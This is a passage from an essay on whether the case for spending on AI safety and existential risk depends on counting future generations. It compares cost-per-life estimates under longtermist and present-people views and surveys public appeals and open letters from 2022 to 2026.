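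Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this test and not the astronomical-stakes argument, which "overshoots". If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should pay for sealed underground colonies, and pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that are only slightly dangerous. It could fund this by cutting Social Security and medical care, until it was voted out. Ball (2022), in *More Longtermism*, quotes a harsher example from the columnist Matt Yglesias, in which killing half of humanity lowers the risk of extinction from 0.001 percent to 0.0001 percent. Counting only the eight billion people alive, this kills four billion to save an expected 72,000, but if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, it saves an expected 90 billion.

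A longtermist can believe in limits on what a government may demand of its citizens, so longtermism doesn't have to justify demands beyond them. But an official would need cost-benefit analysis, rather than those limits, to work out how far $1 billion has to lower the risk before it is worth spending.

Shulman and Thornley also expect a government that followed cost-benefit analysis to remove almost as much existential risk as a strongly longtermist one. The best measures are justified under either approach, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and remove half a percentage point of risk. If early detection has already halved the second chance, safer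 laboratories remove only a quarter of a percentage point.

A total utilitarian may not be satisfied with reducing existential risk "almost as much" as the stricter policy would. If the stricter policy removed another 0.01 percentage points of risk, that would be worth ten billion lives on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives, more than the number of people alive today. Shulman and Thornley reply more convincingly that no democracy would keep the stricter policy, and that longtermists have moral reasons to respect what their fellow citizens want.

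### Whether the two views agree in practice

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among effective altruists, argued more broadly in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that longtermists and "thoughtful" short-termists rarely reach different conclusions, because unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". Yglesias made a similar argument in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*.

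Alexander constructed a case where longtermists and people who count only the living would disagree. One option lifts a billion people out of poverty for certain, and the other has a 1 percent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only the living is indifferent, while a longtermist prefers to prevent the war. But nobody can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain. In a more realistic comparison, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth roughly 7,000 present lives. Good health charities could save that many people for about $30 million, and Alexander thought the same money could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk.

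Whether AI risk work can be justified without counting the far future depends on how high the risk is. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, $30 million lowers the risk by three in ten million, less than a third of the reduction Alexander's argument needs. But they put the risk from AI at 0.1 percent. If it is 10 percent, as Ord estimates, the same money lowers it by thirty times as much as the argument needs.

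In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland tested the claim with rough estimates for several causes. He put the cost of saving one present life at $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through work on biological risks and $4,500 through global health, and the equivalent for animal welfare at $450. AI safety was the cheapest, but he thought the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, which made them too uncertain to justify strongly prioritizing it. He also found it suspicious that people who give future generations full weight and people who give them none would end up working on the same thing.

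The same objection applies to Shulman's argument, because the cost-effectiveness test for government spending is much easier to pass than the one for donations. The American government will spend about $10 million to save an American life, while a donor can save a child from malaria for about $4,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety saves 80,000 present lives at $12,500 each. That is an excellent use of public money, but it costs about three times as much per life as malaria nets.

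Alexander answered that ordinary people don't choose this way. Someone choosing between protecting everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't compare cost-effectiveness. He added that his own limited longtermism came down to a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland thought it would be somewhat dishonest to recruit people to the work without telling them that. Lifland has a point, because calling extinction "extra bad" gives some weight to humanity's continuing, and someone who counts only present lives has no reason to do that.

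The physician Gregory Lewis had already estimated what preventing extinction is worth on a person-affecting view in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). He took 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left to live, or 247 billion years in all. He assumed a 1 percent chance of extinction over the century and supposed that spending $1 billion a year would reduce it by a hundredth. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, he got an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. He concluded that reducing the risk was a good buy compared with health care in rich countries, though probably not the best available.

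His model supports a lower cost of about $3,000 per year of life, since it predicts that each $1 billion saves 330,000 years on average. The $9,200 figure is higher because averaging the costs gives a lot of weight to scenarios where the money achieves little. But even $3,000 is about thirty times Thorstad's benchmark of $100 for the best health charities. If the risk is one in ten, the cost falls to about $300.

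Commenters thought Lewis had left out considerations both for and against spending to prevent extinction. One expected measures against extinction to prevent smaller disasters too, which might make the spending ten times as effective. Another pointed out that most people with person-affecting views still count future misery, and so might not want to prevent extinction. Lewis noted that if only people alive today matter, the benefit of preventing extinction shrinks each year as some of them die. This decline matters less for AI if the danger is only a few years away.

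Few people ignore everyone who isn't born yet. According to *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, a government that did so would also underinvest in ordinary projects, such as flood protection for the people who will live on a floodplain in 2042. Most people, including Karnofsky, fall somewhere between ignoring future people and total utilitarianism. In Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good*, he says the risks from AI are so big and so neglected that they would deserve attention even on much lower estimates of how many people they might affect. He is less convinced that people should work on such risks if the risks were very small.

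### Where they part

The first practical difference is over how long to pause AI development. Suppose a one-year pause costs the United States $300 billion in lost growth. At $10 million a life, that is equivalent to 30,000 deaths, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 0.009 percentage points. If AI would also have prevented a tenth of the country's roughly three million deaths that year, the pause has to lower the risk by about 0.1 points, or eleven times as much. The more good people expect AI to do for them, the less delay they should accept. Bostrom's 2026 timing model applies this reasoning in its most extreme form.

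MacAskill foresaw this problem in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He called any agreement between the two views "very fragile", because people who heard only about the risk to themselves might also hear that AI could give them "a digital immortality of bliss", decide that the gamble was worth taking, and push for faster progress.

The two views also weigh disasters differently. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at one in ten and from nuclear war at one in a thousand, which makes AI 100 times as dangerous by that measure. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent, and Shulman and Thornley assume it would kill at least five billion people. That makes 250 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million from AI if an AI catastrophe killed all eight billion of us. Someone who counts only those deaths should consider AI about three times as dangerous as nuclear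 war.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised the same point about pandemics in an exchange that Lifland collected. An engineered pandemic would more likely kill 99.99 percent of people than everyone, leaving about 800,000 survivors who might rebuild. That is almost as bad as extinction for people alive now, but to a longtermist the survivors could be worth more than everyone who died. This is why longtermists want refuges, which would shelter very few people but might save civilization. Shulman and Thornley think a government should build refuges only if citizens will pay for them out of concern for the future. If each American paid $5 a year, the budget would be $1.65 billion.

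The largest difference is in how much to spend once the cheap measures are in place. A commenter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours told Lifland that donors would probably spend tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and that further donations would achieve perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as the first billion. On Lifland's figures, a tenfold drop in effectiveness would raise the cost of saving a life through AI safety to $3,750, close to the cost through global health.

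The next table shows the total yearly spending on AI safety at which each of three spenders would stop adding money. As before, the value of another $100 is assumed to be inversely proportional to yearly spending, starting from $30 million. The donor and the total utilitarian both compare AI safety with malaria nets, while the government pays up to $10 million per American life saved.

| Spender | If the AI risk is 0.1% | If the AI risk is 10% |
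|---|---|---|
| Donor who counts everyone alive now | below $30 million | $1 billion |
| US government that counts only living Americans | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Total utilitarian, 10¹⁴ future lives | $120 billion | $12 trillion |

Shulman and Thornley estimate from 2020 figures that the world spends less than $100 million a year on AI risk. A government that counted only its own living citizens would therefore have had reason to spend at least ten times that, even at the lower risk. The donor's decision depends much more on the size of the risk. At 0.1 percent, AI safety is a better choice than bed nets only if the donor counts future lives.

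### What public appeals mention

If the case for AI safety does not depend on the far future, its advocates can leave the far future out when they address the public. The Center for AI Safety's single-sentence statement from 2023 compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but does not mention future generations or the cosmos. Yudkowsky and Soares state their central claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That claim is about people now alive, though their online supplement also discusses galaxies.

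In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the text with 1,224 signatures. The letter refers to "a dramatically better future" without specifying whose, and doesn't mention later generations, space or extinction. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and slightly vague, and Soares accused the signers of "softpedaling".

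The omission is weak evidence of what the signers believe. Zvi thinks the drafters were vague on purpose, so that people who disagreed about the danger could all sign. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote separately that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Another looked forward to "a Multipolar galaxy" shared with many superintelligences.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, follows up Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It opens with what AI could do for medicine, science, poverty and the quality of life, and the dangers it names there are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The opening doesn't mention future generations, and it refers to the cosmos only figuratively, when Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like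 rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. State lawmakers who appealed to the AI companies in September 2026 also argued from the risk of a catastrophe caused by the rush to build highly capable AI (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Advocates make a different case to people who might devote their careers to the problem. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* first considers only the present generation. It calculates that a 3 percent chance of extinction in a world of ten billion people means 300 million expected deaths, which it says is enough to make this one of the most serious problems that generation faces. It then calls the figure "a huge underestimate" because it leaves out future generations, and quotes Sagan on the 500 trillion people still to come.
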